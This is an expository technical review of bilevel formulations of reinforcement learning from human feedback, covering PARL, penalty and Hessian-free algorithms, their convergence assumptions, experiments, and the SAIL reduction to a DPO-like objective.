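Chakraborty and colleagues call their solution method A-PARL. It starts from an initial reward model and policy and repeats these steps $T$ times:

1. Hold the reward fixed and take $K$ policy-gradient steps, each estimated from a batch of sampled trajectories.
2. Treat the resulting policy $\theta^K$ as if it were the exact optimum $\theta^*(\phi)$.
3. Sample pairs of trajectories from it, obtain preference labels, and compute both terms of $\nabla F$, using the implicit formula for the sampling term.
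4. Move the reward parameters one step along this gradient.

Without the sampling term, this would be a version of iterative RLHF that makes small reward updates. The sampling term also requires the most computation. In some of the experiments, the networks have 1,024 units per layer. Two consecutive layers of that size have more than a million weights between them, so the full Hessian has over a trillion entries, too many to compute or invert directly. Other researchers have since developed solvers that avoid this inversion, such as penalty methods.

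The published formula for the Hessian is also incomplete. Differentiating an expected reward twice gives one term with the second derivative of the log-probability and another with the product of its first derivatives. Chakraborty and colleagues omit the product term. In the earlier one-step choice, without a penalty, with rewards of 1 and 0 and a policy that picks each response half the time, the correct second derivative is 0, but their formula gives −0.125. Adding 1 to both rewards changes neither people's predicted choices nor the best policy, but it changes the formula's result to −0.375. An implementation that uses automatic differentiation on the objective need not have this error.

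### The convergence theorem and its assumptions

The theorem bounds the average squared length of the upper-level gradient over $T$ reward updates. Treating both levels as minimization problems, as the proof does, it has the form

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\big\|\nabla F(\phi_t)\big\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{F_0-F^*}{\delta} + C\,\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right).$$

$F_0$ is the starting value of the objective and $F^*$ is its lowest possible value. The constant $\delta$ depends on the step size, and $C$ combines smoothness constants. Each step of policy training multiplies the bound on the squared distance to the optimum by $\eta<1$. The overall bound is $O(1/T)$, so doubling the number of reward updates halves it.

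Because $F$ is not convex, a gradient near zero indicates a stationary point, which need not be the best reward. $T$ also counts only reward updates, while most of the computation is in the policy updates. The proof uses one more policy step in each round than in the round before, so 1,000 reward updates require 500,500 policy updates. Under the same assumptions, the rate would be the same if the number of policy steps per round grew only with the logarithm of $T$.

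Those assumptions are demanding. Besides bounded rewards and smooth policies and objectives, Chakraborty and colleagues need three things:

- The lower level has a unique optimal policy for every reward.
- The policy objective satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, $\|\nabla_\theta V\|^2 \ge \tfrac{\mu}{2}\,(V^*-V)$ for some fixed $\mu>0$, where $V^*$ is the optimal value. The gradient can then be small only when the policy is nearly optimal. The Hessian's eigenvalues must also stay away from zero.
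- The algorithm has exact values for the gradients and second derivatives that A-PARL would in practice estimate from samples.

They support the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition with earlier results on softmax policies, which turn scores into probabilities. But a softmax policy violates the condition even in a one-step choice without a penalty. Suppose two actions have rewards of 1 and 0, and the policy picks the better one with probability $\pi$. The shortfall from the optimum is $1-\pi$ and the squared gradient is $\pi^2(1-\pi)^2$. The squared gradient divided by the shortfall is $\pi^2(1-\pi)$, which falls to zero as the policy approaches the optimum, so no fixed $\mu > 0$ satisfies the condition. Raising $\theta$ always increases the expected reward, so there is also no finite optimum, and implicit differentiation lacks the zero-gradient point it needs. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for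 Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024) states more generally that discounted return does not satisfy uniform conditions of this kind. A KL penalty fixes the one-step case by creating a finite optimum with non-zero curvature.

### Experiments with simulated robots

Chakraborty and colleagues used four simulated tasks. In Walker, a two-legged body learns to move forward without falling. In DoorOpen and ButtonPress, a robot arm learns to open a door or press a button whose position varies. In Cheetah, which the main comparison leaves out, a body learns to run fast. Simulated teachers, instead of people, compared trajectories by the task's true reward, sometimes with random errors or a bias towards recent steps to imitate human inconsistency. The researchers measured performance by the true return, averaged over five random seeds.

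The main baseline was PEBBLE, a 2021 method by Lee, Smith and Abbeel that pretrains the agent without rewards and relabels its past experience whenever the reward model changes. The other was PEBBLE combined with SURF, which guesses labels for unlabelled pairs (pseudo-labels) and adds altered copies of existing data. An "oracle" agent trained on the true reward set the target performance.

A-PARL came close to the oracle's return with fewer samples than either baseline, saving up to 63 percent. The samples appear to be simulator steps, in which case the saving is in the agent's practice time, not in human labels.

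The comparison with SURF is weak because Chakraborty and colleagues limited SURF's pseudo-labels and altered copies to keep the comparison fair to A-PARL, and they acknowledge that more of both could improve SURF significantly. PEBBLE is the more informative baseline because it used the same learning rates and other settings as A-PARL.

Even so, the experiments don't show that the sampling term caused the improvement. Testing this would require running A-PARL with the term set to zero and everything else unchanged, and the paper reports no such run. The paper also mentions first-order approximations in the implementation, so the tested method differs from the one in the theorem.

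There is even less evidence on reward overoptimization. Chakraborty and colleagues found that, after 500,000 steps on the door task, A-PARL's agent opened the door and PEBBLE's got stuck. An agent can get stuck because it has exploited a flawed reward or because it has not yet learned the task. Plotting learned reward against true reward during training would separate these explanations, since overoptimization makes the two diverge, but the paper reports only the true return.

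### Predictable comparisons and good behaviour

In the workbench example, the designer's utility is energy use, which the designer cares about, and the designer moves the bench in order to change the arm's behaviour. In the RLHF case, the utility is the log-likelihood of people's choices, but people don't want a policy because it makes their comparisons predictable.

The distinction is easiest to see in a single pair of responses. Let $p$ be the probability that people choose the first, and $q$ the reward model's prediction of it. The expected loss, which is the log-likelihood with its sign reversed, splits into two parts:

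$$-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q) \;=\; \underbrace{H(p)}_{\text{people's inconsistency}} + \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}_{\text{the model's error}}.$$

The entropy $H(p)$ is largest when people are evenly split and zero when they all agree. In ordinary reward modelling the pairs are fixed, so the entropy is a constant that the developer can ignore, but in PARL the developer can lower it by choosing a reward that leads the policy to produce pairs on which people agree.

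The following calculation adds a KL penalty to Chakraborty and colleagues' problem and does not appear in their paper. Without the penalty, the two-response case is degenerate, because any reward gap, however small, makes the policy always choose the higher-scoring response. Both responses in every pair are then the same, each label is equally likely to favor either one, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for every reward function, including one that ranks the responses backwards. PARL's experiments do not have this problem because the robots' starting positions vary, so their trajectories differ even under a fixed policy.

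The penalized version is close to what researchers use. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) states the same nested problem for language models, with a KL penalty and responses drawn independently from the policy, following a method called SAIL. The PARL experiments appear to use soft actor-critic, a training algorithm that adds a bonus for randomness to the policy's reward. A KL penalty with a uniform reference policy is equivalent to this bonus.

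Suppose, then, that people prefer the better of two responses 99 percent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model the true reward gap is $\ln 99$, or about 4.6. The reference policy produces each response half the time, and $\beta=1$, so a learned gap of $\Delta$ gives a policy that picks the better response with probability $\pi=\sigma(\Delta)$. The developer draws two responses independently from this policy. They differ with probability $2\pi(1-\pi)$. Identical pairs stay in the data, with labels assigned at random. The average loss is

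$$L(\Delta) = 2\pi(1-\pi)\,\ell(\Delta) + \big[1-2\pi(1-\pi)\big]\ln 2, \qquad \ell(\Delta) = -0.99\log\sigma(\Delta) - 0.01\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

| Reward gap | Better response chosen | Pairs that differ | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference policy) | 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1.2 (bilevel optimum) | 77% | 36% | 0.54 |
| 4.6 (true gap) | 99% | 2% | 0.68 |

Given enough labels, ordinary refitting recovers the true reward gap from any starting policy that produces both responses, because people's choices between the two don't depend on which policy produced them. The bilevel optimum has a lower loss but is worse for people. At that optimum, the policy still produces the bad response, because comparisons between it and the good one are easy to predict and so lower the loss.

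The distortion is larger than in the earlier two-response example, where people's preferences were less clear. Making preferences even clearer barely helps. If people were unanimous, refitting would push the policy towards choosing the better response every time, but the bilevel optimum would still choose it only 77 percent of the time. Relaxing the penalty to $\beta=0.1$ raises this only to 82 percent, because the developer compensates by shrinking the gap to 0.15.

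This happens because, at the true reward, the model's predictions match people's choice probabilities on every pair, so the gradient's fitting term is zero whatever the policy produces. That leaves only the sampling term, which moves the reward away from the truth whenever a different policy would produce easier comparisons. This holds for any number of responses, as long as the reward model can represent people's preferences exactly.

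### Removing the distortion

As in the earlier example, dropping identical pairs solves the problem when there are only two responses. If the developer redraws until the responses differ, the average loss is $\ell(\Delta)$, which no longer depends on the policy. This loss is smallest at the true gap of 4.6, where the policy picks the better response 99 percent of the time.

The developer has to redraw pairs of identical responses rather than count their loss as zero. Otherwise, the developer could push the average loss towards zero by making the policy produce one response almost always, whether that response is the better or the worse one.

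Redrawing is not enough with three responses. Suppose two are equally good, people prefer either of them to a bad third one 99 percent of the time, and the reward model gives the two good ones the same score. The reference policy is again uniform, with $\beta=1$. Comparisons between the good responses are coin flips even though the responses differ, and the developer can make these comparisons rarer by keeping the bad response common. At the bilevel optimum, the reward gap between the good and bad responses is about 1.1, and the policy produces the bad response 14 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent under the true gap. This case is more realistic than the one with two responses, because many prompts to a language model have several good answers that people find hard to rank.

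A more general fix would subtract $H(p)$ from the loss on each pair, leaving only the model's error. The true reward has zero error on every pair, so it would be an optimum for any number of responses. But estimating $H(p)$ requires several labels for the same pair, which would make the data more expensive.

### Published forms of the objection

Nobody appears to have published this objection to PARL, or a reply to it, but the general idea is older. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes a content recommender that can improve its score either by predicting its users better or by shifting its user base toward people who are easier to predict. The paper argues that designers should manage such incentives, for example by hiding the unintended way to improve the score from the learning algorithm. Ordinary refitting keeps it hidden, but the sampling term exposes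 it.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call the two routes learning and steering. They compare a new model with the current one by splitting the new model's loss into its loss on the current data and the change caused by the data moving. In the two-response example with identical pairs kept, if the current reward model has the true gap, switching to a gap of 1.2 raises the loss on the current comparisons from 0.681 to 0.685. The loss then falls to 0.54 after the policy adapts, so steering accounts for all of the improvement.

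Miller and colleagues, by contrast, describe a setting in which methods for finding stable points converge to a model that maximizes the loss on the data that results from deploying it. Ignoring this feedback can therefore be much worse than accounting for it. This supports PARL only to the extent that the loss measures something the developer wants to reduce.

The sampling term favours rewards under which the policy produces fewer pairs that the reward model confidently misranks, an outcome developers also want. When the reward model confidently ranks a bad response above a good one, people's choices contradict it and the loss on that pair is large. A gap of 4.6 in the wrong direction gives a loss of 4.56 per comparison, compared with 0.69 for a 50/50 guess. But the fitting term corrects the same error directly once the comparisons are collected, so the sampling term adds most when the reward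 model is too simple to fit them all. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that in that case the best-fitting reward can depend on which policy generated the data, even with unlimited labels.

The padded-answer example, with its reward based on length alone, is such a case. With $\beta=1$, the sequential pipeline ended with a mean true utility of 0.04. Suppose that people's choices follow the true utilities under the Bradley–Terry model and that the developer has unlimited comparisons of the policy's current outputs. Small, repeated updates with the fitting term alone settle at 0.16 units of reward per extra 50 words, with a mean true utility of 0.61. The full bilevel objective has its optimum at 0.11 units, also with a mean true utility of 0.61, so almost all of the improvement over the sequential pipeline comes from the fresh comparisons. The updates need to be small because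 a developer who refitted the reward completely to the newest comparisons in each round would swing back and forth between rewarding length and penalizing it.

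## Algorithms for solving the nested problem

A-PARL updates the reward model using the derivative of the optimal policy with respect to the reward. Later algorithms differ mainly in how they compute, approximate or avoid this derivative. A problem with a single number at each level is enough to compare them:

$$\min_x\; f(x,y)=\tfrac12(y-1)^2+\tfrac12x^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y=\arg\min_{y'}\; g(x,y')=\tfrac12(y'-x)^2 .$$

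Suppose the follower's best response is $y=x$ and the leader minimizes $\tfrac12(y-1)^2+\tfrac12x^2$. Substituting $y=x$ turns the leader's objective into $\tfrac12(x-1)^2+\tfrac12x^2$, which has its minimum of 0.25 at $x=0.5$. If the leader instead alternates with the follower and treats $y$ as fixed, its derivative is $x$, so it ends at $x=0$, where the objective is 0.5.

### Why the exact hypergradient is expensive

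Implicit differentiation gives the right answer here. The second derivative of $g$ in $y$ is 1 and the mixed derivative is −1, so $y$ changes by $-(-1)/1=1$ for each unit change in $x$. The hypergradient is $x+1\cdot(y-1)$, which is zero at $x=y=0.5$.

When the follower is a neural network with $m$ parameters, inverting the Hessian takes on the order of $m^3$ operations, so doubling $m$ multiplies the number of operations by about eight. The leader's gradient requires only the product of the inverse and one vector, which the conjugate gradient method can approximate without storing the Hessian. But the method is unreliable when the objective is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, as is common for neural networks. In *Bilevel Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients*, Prakash, He and colleagues (2025) measured the method's error on 100 small networks. The average error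 lay outside the middle half of the results, which they took as a sign of occasional massive errors.

The formula also assumes that the follower has finished training. If $x=0.5$ but $y$ has only reached 0.25, the formula gives −0.25 instead of 0, and the leader moves away from the optimum. To avoid such errors, many algorithms train the policy almost to convergence before every reward update.

Sometimes the derivative doesn't exist. If two responses tie for the highest reward and the policy objective has no penalty, every mixture of the two is optimal, and the slightest change in either reward moves all the probability to the better response. An entropy bonus or a KL penalty makes the optimal policy unique, but many parameter settings can still produce that policy. For example, adding the same number to all the scores in a softmax leaves its probabilities unchanged. The objective is flat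 in that direction, so the Hessian has no inverse.

### Approximating the inverse with a few columns

Prakash and colleagues keep the implicit formula and approximate the Hessian $H$ from a small random sample of its columns, a technique known as the Nyström method. Let $C$ contain the $q$ sampled columns and let $W$ be the $q\times q$ block where the sampled rows and columns meet. The approximation is $H_q = CW^{\dagger}C^\top$, where $\dagger$ denotes a pseudoinverse. Adding a small multiple $\alpha$ of the identity matrix makes it invertible:

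$$(H_q+\alpha I)^{-1}=\frac1\alpha I-\frac1{\alpha^2}\,C\Big(W+\frac1\alpha C^\top C\Big)^{-1}C^\top .$$

The only matrix left to invert is $q\times q$. In their experiments $q$ was 5.

The constant $\alpha$ biases the result because it replaces the inverse of each curvature $c$ with $1/(c+\alpha)$. In the quadratic problem, where $c=1$, the leader ends at $x=1/(2+\alpha)$. With $\alpha=0.1$ that is 0.476, close to the correct 0.5. With $\alpha=50$, the value that Prakash and colleagues used, it is 0.019, and the leader almost ignores the follower's response. If $c$ were 5,000, the same $\alpha$ would give 0.4975. The method therefore captures the follower's response only in directions where the curvature is large relative to $\alpha$. Prakash and colleagues note that earlier work with conjugate gradient needed larger constants of 500 and 10,000.

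They applied the method to training a policy with the help of a critic, a network that estimates future rewards, and not to reward models. The policy is the leader and the critic is the follower. In simulated control tasks with 15 random seeds each, their algorithm, BLPO, matched or outperformed PPO, with clear gains on two walking and hopping robots. In some tasks, training the critic for several steps per policy update without the hypergradient did worse than the full method, which suggests that the hypergradient itself helped.

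The convergence theorem of Prakash and colleagues requires the follower's objective to be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. A critic that is linear in its parameters can satisfy this, but the critics in the experiments were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. The theorem also specifies sampling columns according to the size of their diagonal entries, whereas Prakash and colleagues sampled them uniformly in the experiments. They leave RLHF to future work.

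### Differentiating the Bellman equation

A regularized reinforcement-learning problem has more structure than a general lower-level problem, and Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, use it to avoid second derivatives. Give the policy an entropy bonus of weight $\tau$. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best achievable value from state $s$, and let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ there and acting optimally afterwards. The two satisfy a version of the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that follow it:

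$$V^*(s)=\tau\log\sum_a \exp\!\Big(\frac{Q^*(s,a)}{\tau}\Big),\qquad Q^*(s,a)=r_x(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^*(s')\big].$$

Here $x$ denotes the reward parameters and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The optimal policy is $\pi^*(a\mid s)=\exp\big((Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\tau\big)$. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

$$\nabla_x\log\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac1\tau\big(\nabla_xQ^*(s,a)-\nabla_xV^*(s)\big).$$

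The remaining derivatives come from differentiating the Bellman equation itself:

$$\nabla_xV^*(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^*,\,s'}\big[\nabla_xr_x(s,a)+\gamma\nabla_xV^*(s')\big].$$

This is an ordinary value equation with the reward's gradient in place of the reward. Because $\gamma<1$, it has a unique solution, which is the expected discounted sum of reward gradients along the optimal policy's trajectories. In the earlier one-step example with two responses, this method gives the same derivative as implicit differentiation. For the quadratic problem, the equivalent step is to differentiate the known rule $y=x$ directly, which gives a derivative of 1 and the exact answer of 0.5.

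Yang and colleagues prove convergence for problems with finitely many states and actions. When the transition probabilities are known, their algorithm reuses its estimates from one reward update in the next and needs only a fixed number of policy steps per update. When the probabilities are unknown, the number of policy steps grows with the logarithm of the required accuracy. They also tested SoBiRL, the version for unknown probabilities, on Atari games and simulated robots.

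*Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* (Thoma, Pasztor et al., 2024) studies a leader that can't see how its followers learn. For example, a government that sets tax rates observes what households do but not how they decide. The paper models differences between households as a random context that can change each follower's rewards and environment. Its algorithm, HPGD, estimates the hypergradient from the followers' trajectories alone, so the followers can use any learning method that gets close enough to an optimal policy.

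If the leader does control the followers' training, the accelerated algorithm by Thoma and colleagues can shorten it. The algorithm stops training after a random number of steps and reweights the results to correct for stopping early. This reduces the number of learning steps per leader update from roughly $1/\delta^2$ to $\log(1/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the target size of the gradient. Thoma and colleagues show that RLHF fits their framework as a case with one follower and no context, but their experiments cover reward shaping and tax design.

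### Replacing the lower level with a penalty

Penalty methods avoid differentiating the follower's response. The algorithm chooses $x$ and $y$ together and pays for any shortfall from the follower's optimum. With a penalty of weight $L$, the quadratic problem becomes

$$\min_{x,y}\;\tfrac12(y-1)^2+\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac L2(y-x)^2 .$$

The solution is $x=L/(2L+1)$ and $y=(L+1)/(2L+1)$. At $L=10$ these are 0.476 and 0.524. The follower's variable $y$ no longer equals $x$, because moving it away from $x$ improves the leader's objective while worsening the follower's. At $L=100$, $x$ is 0.4975. A larger weight reduces the error but makes the problem slower to solve. The curvature is 1 in one direction and $2L+1$ in another, so gradient descent must take steps small enough for the steep direction, and the number of steps it needs grows in proportion to $L$.

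*Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* develops this approach for policies, with an algorithm called PBRL and a choice of two penalties. Let $V_x(\pi)$ be policy $\pi$'s expected total reward under reward parameters $x$, after subtracting a regularization cost $\tau h_s(\pi)$ in each state $s$. The value penalty is the policy's shortfall from the best achievable value:

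$$p_{\text{value}}(x,\pi)=\max_{\pi'}V_x(\pi')-V_x(\pi).$$

The Bellman penalty measures the shortfall separately in each state, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards:

$$p_{\text{Bellman}}(x,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_{\pi'}G_x(s,\pi')-G_x(s,\pi)\Big],\qquad G_x(s,\pi)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,Q^*_x(s,a)-\tau h_s(\pi).$$

In a language-model problem that treats the whole response as one action, the two penalties are equal. With the usual KL-penalized objective, both are $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which measures how far the policy $\pi$ is from $\pi^*$, the optimal policy for the current reward.

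The paper proves that a near-minimum of the penalized problem is also a near-minimum of a relaxed bilevel problem, in which the policy may fall slightly short of optimal. Reducing the allowed shortfall by a factor of 100 requires a weight 100 times as large for the value penalty but only 10 times as large for the Bellman penalty. The Bellman penalty's weight grows more slowly because the penalty is strongly convex in the policy's action probabilities. Evaluating this penalty requires the optimal $Q^*$.

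For RLHF, the gradient of the value penalty with respect to the reward parameters is a difference between two policies:

$$\nabla_xp_{\text{value}}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_x}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla r_x(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla r_x(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

In each round, PBRL first trains a nearly optimal policy $\pi^*_x$ for the current reward. It then estimates this difference from samples and updates the reward parameters and the other policy, $\pi$, by one step each. The convergence theorem guarantees an approximately stationary point of the penalized problem after about $L/\varepsilon$ rounds, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated squared gradient. Yang and colleagues point out that $L$ must grow at least as fast as $\varepsilon^{-0.5}$, so the number of rounds grows at least as fast as $\varepsilon^{-1.5}$.

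In the RLHF experiment, the researchers trained agents on three Atari games and generated preferences from the true game score. Each preference was between two clips of 25 time steps. PBRL started with 576 labelled pairs, added 16 more at each round of reward learning and kept the latest 3,000. The baseline was the original deep RLHF method from 2017, which alternates between reward learning and policy training. On Seaquest, the two methods ended with similar scores, but the baseline was less stable. On BeamRider and MsPacman, PBRL scored higher than the baseline, and its results became comparable to those of an agent trained on the true score.

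PBRL trains its policy to maximize reward while also lowering the upper-level loss, so the policy gets a small bonus for producing clips whose comparisons the reward model predicts well. The researchers gave this bonus an initial weight of 0.001, reduced the weight during training, and found that learning was very sensitive to it. They chose a value that made the upper-level loss stabilize, and a practitioner would have to repeat that search for each new task. As with A-PARL, the results include only true scores, so they don't show whether PBRL reduced overoptimization.

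### Updating both levels at once

*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) keeps the penalty but removes the inner training loop. The algorithm maintains two policies. The first maximizes the current reward, and the second also tries to lower the leader's loss, with a weight of $1/L$. Each iteration updates the reward, both policies and a critic for each policy, with smaller steps for the reward so that the policies can track its changes.

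The quadratic problem shows how solving for two followers can replace computing a Hessian. At $x=0$ and $L=10$, the ordinary follower's solution is 0, while the solution for a follower whose objective also includes the leader's is 0.091. Subtracting the second solution from the first and multiplying by $L$ gives an estimated hypergradient of −0.909, against an exact value of −1. In RLHF, the corresponding update lowers the reward for the ordinary policy's outputs and raises it for the other policy's outputs. A larger $L$ reduces the estimate's bias but magnifies the sampling noise, because the difference is multiplied by $L$.

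Zeng and colleagues prove that about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ samples are enough with a fixed entropy bonus. They report that this matches the best earlier bound, from a 2025 inner-loop method by Gaur and colleagues. Inner-loop methods must fix the target accuracy in advance to decide how long each loop runs, whereas the results of Zeng and colleagues' algorithm keep improving if it runs for longer.

Zeng and colleagues also shrink the entropy bonus over time to solve the original problem, which has no bonus. When that problem has several optimal policies, their method converges to the one with the highest entropy. The sample bound is then $\varepsilon^{-10}$, so halving the tolerated squared gradient multiplies the required samples by 1,024, compared with 8 for a fixed bonus. The theorem's schedule also shrinks the bonus very slowly, leaving it at half its original size after a million iterations.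 In a test on a 10-by-10 grid, where the leader places a goal and the follower learns to reach it, the shrinking bonus still gave better results than either of two fixed ones.

### Comparing the guarantees

Published rates are easy to misread because papers measure accuracy differently. HPGD, the algorithm of Thoma and colleagues, needs on the order of $\delta^{-4}$ leader updates, or $\varepsilon^{-2}$ in the units used here, to bring the squared gradient below $\delta^2$. Zeng and colleagues list HPGD at $\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples, which may be the original figure without this conversion. The table omits logarithmic factors. Its rates count leader updates, each of which can require many samples, unless marked "samples".

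| Method | Main lower-level assumptions | Cost of reaching a squared gradient of ε | Work per leader update | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-PARL (Chakraborty and colleagues) | Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, invertible Hessian | 1/ε | Near-optimal policy, inverse Hessian | Simulated robots |
| BLPO (Prakash and colleagues) | Strong convexity | 1/ε, plus an approximation error that remains | Several critic steps, one small inverse | Simulated robots |
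| SoBiRL (Yang and colleagues) | Finite states and actions, entropy bonus | 1/ε with exact gradients; ε^−3.5 samples otherwise | Near-optimal policy, first derivatives | Atari games, simulated robots |
| HPGD (Thoma and colleagues) | Entropy bonus | ε^−2 | Near-optimal policy, sampled trajectories | Reward shaping, tax design |
| PBRL (*Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*) | Regularized, smooth policy objective | L/ε, for the penalized problem | Near-optimal policy, first derivatives | Atari games |
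| Single-loop actor-critic (Zeng and colleagues) | Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, invertible Hessian | ε^−3 samples with a fixed bonus; ε^−10 with a shrinking one | One step for each of two policies and two critics | Four-layer language model |

All of these results guarantee only stationary points.

### Neural policies and language models

The convergence theorems don't carry over to neural language models. Those for PBRL and the single-loop algorithm assume that the agent can eventually return to any state, but a language model that writes one token at a time never returns to an earlier, shorter text. Treating the whole response as one action avoids this problem but makes some action probabilities extremely small. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so the least likely one has a probability of at most $10^{-470}$. In the tabular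 result that Zeng and colleagues cite, the constant in the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition scales with the square of the smallest action probability. A constant this small makes the convergence bound meaningless in practice.

The $\varepsilon^{-10}$ result relies on an assumption that fails even in tiny problems. It assumes that the Hessian is invertible for all policy parameters, with a positive lower limit on its size that holds however small the entropy bonus becomes. The softmax policies in the analysis violate this because adding a constant to every score in a state leaves the policy unchanged. Fixing one score per state removes this redundancy, but in a choice between rewards of 1 and 0, the curvature at the optimum still falls from 0.20 to 0.0000045 as the bonus weight drops from 1 to 0.1, and no positive lower limit can hold as the weight approaches zero.

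The PBRL result linking near-minima of the penalized problem to those of the relaxed bilevel problem assumes only that the upper-level objective is bounded, so it also holds for neural policies. But no known algorithm is guaranteed to find such a near-minimum for a neural policy.

Of the six methods in the table, only the single-loop algorithm was tested on a language model in its original paper. Zeng and colleagues used small four-layer transformers as the policy and the reward model, and trained the policy to write tweets with positive sentiment. A rule-based sentiment analyzer supplied the preferences instead of people. Their algorithm reached higher sentiment than both standard RLHF and a version that alternates between reward and policy updates on fresh pairs but ignores how the policy responds to the reward.

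The comparison with the alternating version is more informative, because both methods learn from fresh comparisons and differ mainly in the hypergradient. The A-PARL paper lacked this kind of test. However, Zeng and colleagues set the entropy bonus to zero throughout, which neither of their theorems allows. They also couldn't easily compute the upper-level objective, so they reported the analyzer's scores instead. The developer wanted higher sentiment, but higher scores don't show that the algorithm solved the bilevel problem better. Researchers working with larger language models have generally instead used the closed-form link between reward and policy to eliminate the lower level.

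## Reducing the two levels to one for language models

For a KL-penalized language model, the closed-form link between a reward and its optimal policy makes most of these algorithms unnecessary. *SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) uses this link to turn PARL's nested problem into a single objective that closely resembles DPO.

### Deriving the single objective

The nested problem has the model's own responses supply the comparisons:

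$$\min_r\; -\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y_1,y_2\sim\pi_r^*}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]\quad\text{s.t.}\quad \pi_r^*=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The lower level's closed-form solution gives $r=\beta\log(\pi_r^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$. Substituting this into the upper level cancels the $Z(x)$ terms, as in DPO.

The problem still asks for the best $r$. But every policy that gives each response some probability is optimal for some reward, so a search over policies covers the same ground as a search over rewards. Replacing $\pi_r^*$ with a network $\pi_\theta$ leaves

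$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}\big[f_\theta\big],\qquad f_\theta=\log\sigma(h_w-h_l).$$

As in DPO, $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the rewards that the policy implies for the preferred and rejected responses. The objective is the DPO loss with its sign reversed, except that the pairs come from the policy being trained. Ding and colleagues note that bilevel problems in general cannot be reduced to one level this way. The reduction works only because the lower level is exactly KL-penalized reward maximization.

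### The two parts of the gradient

Changing $\theta$ changes both the score of each pair and the chance of drawing it, so the gradient has two terms:

$$\nabla J=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f_\theta\big]}_{\text{DPO term}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[f_\theta\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\big]}_{\text{generation term}}.$$

The DPO term makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The generation term is PARL's sampling term without the inverse Hessian. It needs only log-probabilities that DPO training already computes.

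The score $f_\theta$ is never positive. It is close to 0 when the policy's implied reward is much higher for the preferred response than for the rejected one, −0.69 when the two rewards are equal, and strongly negative when the rejected response has the much higher reward. When pairs are sampled from the policy, the gradients of their log-probabilities average to zero, so only a pair's score relative to the average matters. The generation term therefore makes the policy produce more of the pairs whose labels it predicts well.

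Ding and colleagues' interpretation of this as a push towards diverse pairs and efficient exploration seems too generous, because the generation term discourages comparisons that the model can't yet predict, and a new kind of response usually leads to those. Because the reduction is exact, the objection that PARL rewards predictable comparisons applies to SAIL too. In the earlier example where people prefer the better of two responses 99 percent of the time, the DPO term pushes a reward gap of 2 up with a slope of 0.02, while the generation term pushes it down with a slope of 0.09.

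### Where the responses and labels come from

The derivation assumes a preference oracle: people, or a stand-in for them, who can label every new pair. Ding and colleagues wanted to avoid the cost of this labeling, so none of their three variants requires new labels from people. The letters in each variant's name give the sources of its prompts, responses and preferences, in that order: D for the dataset, P for the policy and R for a reward model.

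| Variant | Responses | Labels | Extra gradient | Added training time over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDP | Dataset | The policy's implied preferences | Self-labelling term | 12% |
| DPP | Policy | The policy's implied preferences | Generation and self-labelling terms | 86% |
| DPR | Policy | An existing reward model | Generation term | 189% |

DPR still uses an oracle, a published reward model with about 7 billion parameters. The reward models Ding and colleagues used agreed with the labels in their datasets about 75 to 82 percent of the time. The other two variants use the policy itself to generate labels. The policy's implied rewards give a probability $\sigma(h_1-h_2)$ that the first response is better, and the algorithm labels that response as preferred with that probability. Because these labels also depend on $\theta$, the gradient has a third term, $\mathbb{E}[f_\theta\nabla f_\theta]$,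 here called the self-labelling term.

In practice, all three variants mix these pairs into ordinary DPO training, so the experiments optimize a blend of DPO and the derived objective. One setting controls the share of new pairs, and another scales the extra gradient. Ding and colleagues focused on shares of at most 30 percent for the variants that generate responses, to limit the added time.

### Results

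Ding and colleagues first tuned both settings on a small model, Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, using 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with the preferred responses in the dataset. The best runs improved on DPO's win rate by 3.9 points for DDP, 11.6 for DPP and 11.4 for DPR. Selecting the best runs from a sweep probably inflates these gains somewhat.

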